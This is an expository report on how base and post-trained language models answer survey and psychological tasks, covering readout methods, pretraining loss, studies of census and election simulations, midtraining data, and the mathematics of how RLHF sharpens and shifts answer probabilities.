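# Base and instruction-tuned language models as subjects of psychological tasks

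## Two kinds of language model and three ways to read an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. A base model has been trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further, in a stage called post-training, to act as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on chat models. Psychologists and computer scientists now give both kinds of model the tasks they would give human participants, such as opinion surveys, decision problems and judgements about words. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models against transcripts of hundreds of behavioural experiments, with nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The outcome of such a test depends on which kind of model the researcher picked and which of several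 quantities the researcher recorded as its answer.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into next-token probabilities, which are positive and sum to one (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

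Pretraining adjusts the network so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that really do come next in a huge body of text. For a passage with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the quantity to be made small is

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

where p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability of the third token given the two before it. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, point out that minimising this loss amounts to bringing the model's distribution over texts as close as possible to the distribution in the data, by a standard measure of distance.

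That objective does not mark a question as something to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?". A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common in text. In another example, a very large base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It starts correctly with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, completes the same opening with two sentences on Bush and his dates in office. Both outputs contain the fact, but they belong to different kinds of document. A survey item put to a base model is likewise the start of a document that could continue in many ways.

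Post-training usually combines three methods. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe, applies them in sequence. Each stage trains the model from the previous stage on a different type of data.

Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to produce replies and not user queries. They also wrap each example in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark the system, user and assistant turns. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 needed about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. After this stage, the model replies to a question and stops when the reply is complete.

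Preference training uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a human or AI judge's decision about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as the judges would. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In both methods the training signal applies to whole answers, including answers to avoid, whereas in instruction tuning it applies to individual tokens. According to Lambert, preference training mostly affects style, which for him includes tone, format and subtler preferences that are hard to specify.

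Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics with a known result. The model generates attempts and is rewarded for the correct ones. Tülu 3 did this on a small scale, with about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did so on a much larger scale for its R1 model, using 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

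Actual training recipes are more complicated than this sequence. DeepSeek R1's training alternated between supervised examples and reinforcement learning, and several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then distil them into one. So two chat models from different companies may have been trained in quite different ways.

### Three readouts of one survey item

Suppose a survey item gives the statement "Most people can be trusted" and two options, A for agree and B for disagree. A researcher can take at least three quantities as the model's answer, and this report calls each one a readout. All figures for this item, in the table and the text after it, are invented.

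| Readout | What the researcher does | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | Reads the next-token probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them | 80% agree, 20% disagree |
| Generated text | Has the model answer 100 separate times and counts | 78 agree, 22 disagree |
| Stated distribution | Asks the model to write down what percentage of people would choose each option | 45% agree, 55% disagree |

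The option probabilities come from a single pass through the network. Say that the next token is "A" with probability 0.48 and "B" with probability 0.12, and that the remaining 0.40 is spread over everything else in the vocabulary. The researcher discards the remainder and rescales:

option probability of A = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)] = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used this method on 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. When a poll offered refusal as an option, they left it out of the rescaling and measured its share separately.

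Rescaling hides how much probability the options had originally. A model that gave "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.001 would also come out at 80 to 20, even though it would write something else 99.5% of the time. This happens with chat models. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reports replies that open with "As an AI model I cannot...", where the first token is "As" and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" don't reflect the refusal. Some researchers supply the opening words "My answer is" and read the probabilities after them. That is one of eight ways of getting a closed answer that Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared on chat models in *Survey Response Generation*. When the task was to predict how individual Germans said they voted in 2017, having the model write one valid option in a fixed format scored 0.24 higher than reading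 the first-token probabilities, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gap arose because the probability methods more often produced no valid answer.

Generated text is what a user would see. If the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, the invented model agrees every time. If it samples, the answers vary, and a setting called temperature controls how much. For a temperature t, the program raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one:

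p_t(x) = p(x)^(1/t) / Σ p(y)^(1/t), summing over all tokens y

At temperature t = 1, the probabilities do not change. At t = 0.7 the split of 80 to 20 becomes 88 to 12, and at t = 2 it becomes 67 to 33. As t approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The ranking of the options by probability stays the same at every positive temperature.

When a model replies with only the option letter at temperature 1, repeated sampling is a slower way to estimate the option probabilities. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that, for one OLMo model of 7 billion parameters on one set of questions, 100 free-text answers per question gave nearly the same distribution as the probabilities. The average distance between the two was 0.034, measured by how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. The two methods can disagree when a model writes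 a preamble or a chain of reasoning first, because its choice then depends on text that does not yet exist when the researcher reads the first-token probabilities. Small samples also add noise. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) draws five answers at temperature 0.7, so its percentages can only be multiples of 20.

A stated distribution is also text, but it describes a population. It does not directly use the probability that the model would itself write "A", and the two can differ even when the prompt contains the right numbers. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The next-token probabilities of heads and tails were far from that bias. The percentages the models wrote out were much closer to it, as were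 the results when models wrote a string of 30 flips in a single response.

The same split appears on real survey questions. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three chat models to answer items from the World Values Survey as a typical member of a given country. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest probability differed from the one with the highest stated percentage. On a measure of spread, the human answers averaged 0.77. The stated distributions scored 0.83 to 0.87, slightly too flat, and the option probabilities scored 0.17 to 0.51, much too concentrated. Liu and colleagues call the option probabilities the model's behaviour and the stated distribution its knowledge. These labels are useful, though "behaviour" fits best where the model answers immediately with a letter.

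### The same model before and after post-training

In a paired comparison, a researcher tests a base model against the chat model made from it to learn what post-training does to any of these readouts. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, so a difference in their answers to the same input comes from post-training. An unrelated base model and chat model would probably also differ in size, pretraining data and developer, any of which could account for a difference in their answers. The paired comparison is a natural experiment in the sense that the developer applied the treatment for commercial or engineering reasons, and the researcher can compare the model before and after it. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a methods guide for psychologists, recommends comparing base with tuned models for this reason, and Binz and colleagues measured each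 post-trained model in their study against its own base.

Early studies often had limited information about how models were trained. Santurkar and colleagues used vendors' public information to sort nine commercial models into base models and models tuned on human feedback, and warned that a model in the base group might have had instruction tuning. Comparisons between base and tuned models are still limited by what developers release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family released with its data and checkpoints from every stage of training, but notes that a leading competitor, Qwen 3 32B, has no released base model.

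Checkpoints from every stage of post-training let researchers test which stage made a model differ from its base. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters. One branch goes from the base model through instruction tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning, while six other versions had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base. However, the instruction-tuned model in the ordinary assistant branch started from a model that had already learned to write out its reasoning, so its differences from the base reflect both kinds of training. Researchers must also decide what counts as the same input, since a chat model is trained to use a chat template and a base model has none.

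### Studying the model and predicting people

Researchers give survey items to language models either to learn how a model itself tends to answer or to test how well it predicts people's answers. Many studies shift from one purpose to the other.

Santurkar and colleagues were trying to measure the model's disposition when they gave it poll questions with no added context and recorded its default distribution of answers. They added that they did not take models to have opinions of their own, only to reflect those of the people involved in their design. Ahnert and colleagues wanted to predict people's answers. They described a particular voter in the prompt, asked for that voter's answer, and explicitly distinguished simulating people from "evaluating the LLM itself". Such predictions can be judged only against what people did, whereas a model's disposition can be established without human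 data.

Binz and colleagues score predictions by the negative log of the probability that the model gave to each human response, averaged over responses, so lower is better. The trust item shows how a prediction that gets the majority wrong can score better than one that gets it right. Suppose that 60% of people agree. The option probabilities of 80 to 20 get the majority right and score 0.78, but the stated distribution of 45 to 55 gets it wrong and scores 0.72. A 50 to 50 prediction scores better than both, at 0.69, because confident predictions score badly when people are divided. A researcher who wanted to know which answer the model would give and one who wanted to forecast the survey would be right to choose different readouts here.

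A score for one purpose can mislead when it is used as evidence for the other. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the stated distributions of a chat model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options and the model's stated percentages are nearly flat as well, so the high rank need not mean that the model's disposition resembles that of Mongolian respondents.

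## What a base model's probabilities measure

Pretraining pushes a base model's probabilities towards the proportions in which different continuations occur in its training text. The probability the model gives to an answer option therefore estimates how often that option would come next in text of a certain kind. Whether this estimate is also evidence about people depends on who wrote the text, what they chose to write down and how the researcher poses the question.

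### Cross-entropy and the distribution of text

Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus contain nearly the same passage, in which an interviewer asks whether someone owns a car. In 70 of them the next word is "yes" and in 30 it is "no". A model gives "yes" the probability q and "no" the probability 1 − q. Its average loss at this point in the documents is

L(q) = −[0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)]

This quantity is the cross-entropy between the text and the model. Its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss is lowest. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. It grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the model then gives almost no probability to the answer in the 30 documents that continue with "no". A model therefore minimizes its loss by reproducing the split, even though a model that had to pick one answer would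 do best to pick "yes" every time.

The same holds for any number of continuations. If p(x) is the share of continuation x in the text and q(x) is the model's probability for it, the loss has two parts:

−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, 0.611 in the example, which training cannot reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of distance that Verine and colleagues refer to. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the text.

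Most real passages appear only once, so the network has to pool similar passages, and its estimate depends on which ones it treats as similar. Training is also not guaranteed to reach the minimum loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that it should at least leave no "easy wins". If a model were 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on the whole set would reduce the loss, so training should already have made this simple correction. They treat this as a plausible assumption supported by partial proofs. Their calibration tests, which a later section covers, support it for base models that answer without reasoning first.

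### From text to respondents and populations

In the car example, seventy people said yes and thirty said no, but none of them was 70% sure of owning a car. An option probability of 0.7 is likewise a proportion across many possible continuations, not the strength of one respondent's belief.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, describe base models as "pure statistical models of plausible text". This is an advantage for their study, which needs a measure of how predictable the text is. They convert the probability p of each word in a passage into its surprisal, −log₂ p, so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. They then test whether people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. A survey researcher, however, wants to know about a population, which the text may misrepresent for two reasons.

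One is that writers are not a random sample. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, point out that the internet users behind the training text do not represent most populations of interest, and that the text stops at a fixed date. The share of an answer in the text depends on the answers within each group and on how much each group writes:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | group) × P(group)

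Suppose people under 40 make up 40% of adults but write 80% of the text on some topic. Suppose also that 75% of them agree with a statement, compared with 40% of older people. The text would show 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 68% agreement, while the actual rate among adults would be 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 54%. A model that matched the text perfectly would therefore overestimate agreement among adults by 14 percentage points.

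The other reason is reporting bias. People write about what is remarkable and leave out what readers take for granted. Passengers often post about a four-hour wait but seldom about a train that arrives on time. A base model trained on such posts would correctly assign a high probability to "late" after "My train today was", because that is how the posts usually continue, but the probability would be a poor estimate of how often trains are late. Weighting the groups correctly does not solve this problem, because what people write differs from what they experience within every group. Kuribayashi and colleagues hypothesize that instruction tuning amplifies reporting biases already in the training text.

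### How the prompt and the answer format change the estimate

A prompt also implies a document and an author. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, a model may predict "home" after "Can you come" and "bananas" after "Can you eat". *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) uses this to simulate different participants in the same experiment, changing only the title (such as Mr, Ms or Mx) and surname in the prompt. A prompt that names nobody still implies an author. The item "Most people can be trusted", with options A and B, could come from a psychology questionnaire, a forum poll or a textbook exercise. The model's probability for each option is in effect an average over such sources, weighted by how well each fits the wording. Adding "Question:" and "Answer:" makes an exam a more likely source, and in an exam the next letter depends on the answer key rather than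 anyone's opinion.

Open answers create a different problem because one answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which begin with different tokens. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.20, "Yeah" 0.12, "Sure" 0.08 and "No" 0.25. The most probable token is "No", although the affirmative answers add up to 0.40. For the 2016 vote, Argyle and colleagues added the probabilities of "Donald", "Trump" and their upper- and lower-case variants before rescaling. For longer answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses, have another model reduce each to a short form, and then count those with the same meaning together.

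Lettered options spare the researcher from grouping different wordings of the same answer, but a letter can be likely for reasons unrelated to the option beside it. "A", for example, is also a word that begins many English sentences. If the model gives little probability to any of the letters, these unrelated reasons may account for most of the probability that the researcher rescales to sum to one.

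### Option letters and the American census

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested how much a model's survey answers depend on the option letters and their order. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters and included base models such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and GPT-3, and tuned models up to GPT-4. Each prompt contained a question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers rescaled the letters' probabilities and compared them with the survey answers of about 3.2 million people.

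They measured how evenly the answers were spread by normalised entropy, which for k options is

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log k

Normalized entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option is equally likely. In the census data, it is high for the question about sex, on which Americans split almost evenly, and low for the question about whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, to which most answer no. A given base model, however, had similar entropy on both questions. Entropy varied much more between models than between questions, and it rose with model size.

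This made the researchers suspect that the content of the questions had little influence. They repeated each question with its options in every possible order, up to 5,000 orders for long lists and 50 for OpenAI's models, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to content would choose "A" equally often as any other letter, on average. The excess is the model's A-bias:

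A-bias = average probability of "A" − 1/k

Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

The researchers then shuffled both the letters and their positions to separate the two effects. Small models favoured the letter "A" more strongly than the first place in the list. When "I" replaced "B", the small models favoured "I", which fits the explanation that they prefer letters that are also words that often begin a sentence. Labels such as R, S and N reduced the letter bias somewhat, but the models then favoured particular positions more.

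Averaging over all orders cancels these biases. If a model gave "A" 80% on the trust item whichever option came first, "agree" would get 80% in one order and 20% in the other, or 50% on average. The base models behaved much like this. After averaging, their normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size. Tuned models varied more from question to question, but all were still closer on average to a uniform distribution than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

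Near-uniform answers also make a model look most like whichever groups are most evenly divided, as happened with Mongolia in the previous section. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. The pattern offers another explanation for Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models best matched moderate and lower-income Americans, since those groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories.

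The result is strong evidence against treating a base model's letter probabilities under a single option order as its opinion or that of the people who wrote its training text. It is weaker evidence about what the model has learned. A small model that nearly always picks "A" would average out to uniform across option orders even if it had learned the census figures. This explanation is less convincing for larger models, though "What is this person's sex?" is an odd question when the prompt describes no person. The researchers got very similar results with eight other prompts, including second-person questions and an interview format, but all of them kept the list of options.

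### Voters simulated with GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues obtained far better agreement from GPT-3, a base model released in 2020, by describing a person first. For each respondent in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory from that respondent's own answers. It gave the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and whether they discussed politics. For 2012 and 2016, it also gave their state of residence and feelings about the flag. The text ended with "In 2016, I voted for", or the equivalent for another year, and the researchers read the probabilities of the candidates' names rather than of option letters.

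They call the method silicon sampling. In the formula for P(answer) above, it replaces the mix of people who wrote the training text with the mix in the survey. This can correct for who writes if the model's probabilities are right within each group. The table compares GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote with the Republican share in the survey. It also shows how often the candidate GPT-3 rated more probable was the one the respondent reported voting for.

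| Election | GPT-3, Republican vote | ANES, Republican vote | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, strong partisans | Agreement, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so its agreement with 2020 votes cannot come from text about that election's outcome. But the backstories included party and ideology, and a model needs little knowledge of voters to predict that a strong Republican votes Republican. Among independents, whose party affiliation doesn't indicate their vote, agreement in 2020 was close to chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find this group especially hard to predict.

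Two other tests depended less on vote choice. In one, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, again after a backstory. Human judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists and 61.7% of the human ones. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the human ones. In the other test, GPT-3 was given a person's answers to eleven survey questions and supplied the twelfth. The associations between answers were on average almost as strong as in the human data.

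The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Argyle and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could fill in one answer when the prompt already contained real information about the respondent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave their models no such information. They also had models complete whole questionnaires, with each prompt containing only the model's own earlier answers. They then trained a classifier to tell these questionnaires from real ones. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time on the census questions and at least 99% of the time on the 2016 ANES questions Argyle and colleagues had used. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that predicting a missing answer does not show that a model can generate a realistic population without human data, one of the uses Argyle and colleagues had proposed.

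That conclusion is sound as a warning, but the ANES test was not a direct replication. It excluded OpenAI's models, including GPT-3, because of their cost. A classifier is also a strict test, since it can use any regularity that separates two sets of questionnaires, even when their overall vote shares agree. Together, the studies support using a base model to estimate how a described person would continue a sentence, and checking the estimate against human data. They give little support to treating the answer letters a model predicts after a bare survey item as public opinion.

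### Assistant text in current base models

GPT-3 predates ChatGPT, but developers of newer base models often include instructions, model-written answers and conversations in pretraining, usually in a late stage called midtraining. These models are still trained only to predict the next token, but some of the text they predict comes from an assistant. *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's post announcing a 400-billion-parameter model, says that most "base" releases have some instruction data "baked in".

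Open training recipes show how this happens. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, the midtraining pool for OLMo 2 held 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. *Olmo 3* reports that question-and-answer pairs and chat data were left out of the first 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, partly because such data have an outsized effect on test results, and were then added in a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens. FLAN made up 5.0% of this stage, instruction-tuning data from Tülu 3 made up 1.1%, and written-out reasoning, much of it from other models, made up about 8%. The stated purpose was to prepare the model for post-training.

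Instructions and reasoning together made up less than 0.3% of the tokens in those two stages, but the developers describe their effect as outsized. A prompt in the form of a question followed by "Answer:" also resembles these data more than it resembles most web pages. Because Olmo 3's base model has already learned from assistant-style answers, a paired comparison that starts from it may understate the full effect of assistant training.

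Olmo 3's developers also filtered the ordinary web pages in the corpus. They trained a classifier to recognise good text, using examples that included UltraChat, a set of machine-written dialogues, and WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. Pages that scored well could appear up to seven times in the training mix. The model therefore learns a text distribution that differs from the web as people wrote it and may lean towards pages that read like a chatbot's replies.

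Other developers generate such text on a larger scale. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text, including textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions. For a later coding model, *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes having a chat model write questions and answers about web documents, along with multi-turn records of an AI agent working on programming tasks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a milder intervention, giving more weight to very high-quality sources at the end of pretraining.

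The corpus can also contain the tests. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, found benchmark questions in commonly used pretraining data and concluded that quality filters probably increase their share. Famous psychology experiments pose a similar risk. Their results appear in many textbooks, so a model may give the usual human answer because it has seen the published finding. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* addressed this risk by changing the details of three of its four experiments.

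Arcee AI released a checkpoint, TrueBase, for researchers who want a cleaner starting point. The company saved it after 10 trillion tokens of training, before the final reduction in the learning rate, and says it was trained without instruction data. But not all of its training text was written by people. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full 17-trillion-token run, largely by rephrasing existing text. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the checkpoint, so if the run used all the synthetic text, TrueBase was trained on at least a trillion tokens of it.

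## How preference training sharpens and shifts the probabilities

Preference training shifts a model's probabilities away from the proportions in its training text and towards answers that judges score highly. A score doesn't measure how often each good answer should appear. The probabilities a chat model gives to answer options therefore mix what it learned from text with what the judges liked. For RLHF, an exact formula describes this mixture, but real training only partly meets the formula's assumptions.

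### The objective and its optimum

Let p_old(y) be the probability of answer y before preference training. Since instruction tuning usually comes first, p_old is seldom the base model's probability. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for the answer. Developers look for new probabilities p_new that make the following quantity as large as possible:

J = Σ p_new(y) r(y) − β Σ p_new(y) log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

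The first sum is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the old one. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

Without the KL penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of judges prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A model that only maximised reward would give the first answer every time.

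To find the optimum with the penalty in place, combine the two sums into one:

J = −β Σ p_new(y) log [p_new(y) / (p_old(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product p_old(y) exp(r(y)/β) does not sum to one over the answers. Dividing it by its total, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, p*:

p*(y) = p_old(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J = β log Z − β Σ p_new(y) log [p_new(y) / p*(y)]

The term β log Z does not depend on p_new. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of p_new from p*, which is smallest when the two are equal. So J is largest when p_new(y) is proportional to p_old(y) exp(r(y)/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. DPO's loss comes from rearranging this formula, so it targets the same optimum.

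For any two answers a and b, Z cancels:

p_new(a) / p_new(b) = [p_old(a) / p_old(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

Answers with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio, whatever the value of β. A difference in rewards changes the ratio exponentially. If β is 0.1, a reward lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. An answer that starts with a nonzero probability never falls to exactly zero, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for a finite set of options, but it can become too rare to appear in any realistic sample.

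### Sharpening and shift in a four-option item

Suppose a model gives the four options of a survey item probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 before preference training. These figures and the rewards below are invented.

In one special case, the reward rises in step with the log of the old probability, so that r(y) = α log p_old(y) for some positive α. Then exp(r(y)/β) is p_old(y) to the power α/β, and

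p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + α/β)

This is the temperature formula from the first section, with t = 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the optimal probabilities are the old ones squared and rescaled, the same as those from sampling the old model at temperature 0.5. They are about 0.03, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.07. Because training here only sharpens the distribution, sampling from the new model at temperature 2, which takes square roots and rescales, restores the old probabilities.

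Suppose instead that r/β is 1 for the third option and 0 for the rest. Multiplying 0.35 by e, about 2.72, and rescaling all four probabilities gives about 0.06, 0.25, 0.59 and 0.09. This is a shift because the third option is now more likely than the second, and no change in temperature can reverse their order to restore the original probabilities.

| Option | Before | Sharpened | Sharpened, then temperature 2 | Shifted | Shifted, then temperature 2 |
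|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Fourth | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

A shift can also keep the options in the same order, as when the same reward on the second option gives about 0.06, 0.64, 0.21 and 0.09. But the third option is still 3.5 times as likely as the first, whereas squaring the probabilities would have made it 12.25 times as likely. Plotting log p_new against log p_old is therefore a stricter check than comparing ranks. Sharpening puts the options on a straight line with a slope above one, while a shift moves some of them off any such line.

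Raising the temperature can correct overconfidence that comes from sharpening, as the section on calibration discusses. Sharpening alone cannot change how often a model's top answer is correct, and a later section uses this to test whether post-training does anything more. Measures of spread hardly distinguish sharpening from shifting. Normalised entropy is 0.90 for the original probabilities, 0.73 after the sharpening and 0.76 after the shift.

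Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature is the only linear rescaling of a model's scores that never changes which option ranks first. They also prove that a higher temperature increases uncertainty in a single choice among options. But they challenge the common claim that it makes generated text more diverse, since text generators apply temperature separately at each token.

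Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely wordings, so each full reply has a probability of 0.06. The other 40% of the time, it replies "No" and stops. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies and rescaling gives "No" 82%, because its probability isn't split among several wordings. Squaring token by token gives "No" only 31%. Sharpening over whole replies can therefore change which opinion is more likely, even though it preserves the ranking of individual replies. Preference training applies its reward to whole replies, so its effect on generated text need not look like a temperature change even when the reward meets the special condition. The two calculations agree when the answer is a single letter.

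### Familiar text and human judges

Judges who rewarded only predictability would be strange judges, but predictability could be part of what they reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and call this typicality bias. They draw on findings in psychology that people come to like what they meet often and more readily judge easily processed statements to be true. They model the reward as a sum of the answer's real merit and its typicality, plus noise. Leaving out the noise,

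r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_old(y)

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

The power term sharpens the probabilities, and the exponential term shifts them toward answers of greater merit. When answers have equal merit, the exponential term is the same for each, so only the sharpening remains. Zhang and colleagues have in mind jokes and stories, where many answers are about equally good and judges favor the more typical ones. An opinion item has no correct answer either, but judges may still prefer some opinions to others, so a shift is quite possible there.

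*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It takes 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and estimates α, a measure of how much helpfulness rises with the log-probability that a base model gives to the text. The estimate is 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base.

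The evidence that α is positive is convincing, but its estimated size is harder to use. The test averages log-probability over the tokens of an answer, whereas the formula needs the total for the whole answer, so 0.57 cannot go directly into the exponent. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality in other ways. Clear, well-organised writing is probably both more helpful and more predictable, in which case part of α would reflect real quality.

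Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for several answers, such as five, with their probabilities, much like the stated distributions described earlier. They argue that the most likely reply to such a request is a varied set, and report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as from asking for one answer at a time. However, the gain may come mostly from requesting several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request to list all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request scored 92.8% on coverage and verbalized sampling 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the scores were 92.4% and 89.3%.

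### Preference collapse and equal rewards

Typicality bias is a fault in the judgements. Xiao and colleagues locate another source of narrowing in the objective itself, and it would remain if the reward model represented people's preferences perfectly. Reward models usually assume that the share of judges who prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

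The odds of preference are then exp(r(a) − r(b)). With β = 1, the new odds under the ratio formula are the old odds times the odds of preference.

Suppose that 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, which is odds of 7 to 3. With β = 1, a model that started by choosing each fruit half the time would end up choosing apples 70% of the time, matching the people. If it started at 80% for apples, it would end at 90%. If it started at 10%, it would end at only 21%, so it would still usually choose oranges even though most people prefer apples. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the odds of preference to the tenth power, about 4,800, and the model would choose apples more than 99% of the time from all three starting points. Lowering β therefore reduces the effect of the starting model's bias but nearly eliminates the minority answer.

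Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the starting model already puts nearly all the probability on one answer and the reward can hardly change that. They generated pairs of responses with two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model's relative probability for the first response was often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that response length may be the cause, because each extra token lowers the probability of a text, so two responses can differ enormously in probability just because their lengths differ. If so, the problem should be milder for survey items, where the competing answers are single letters, than for conversation.

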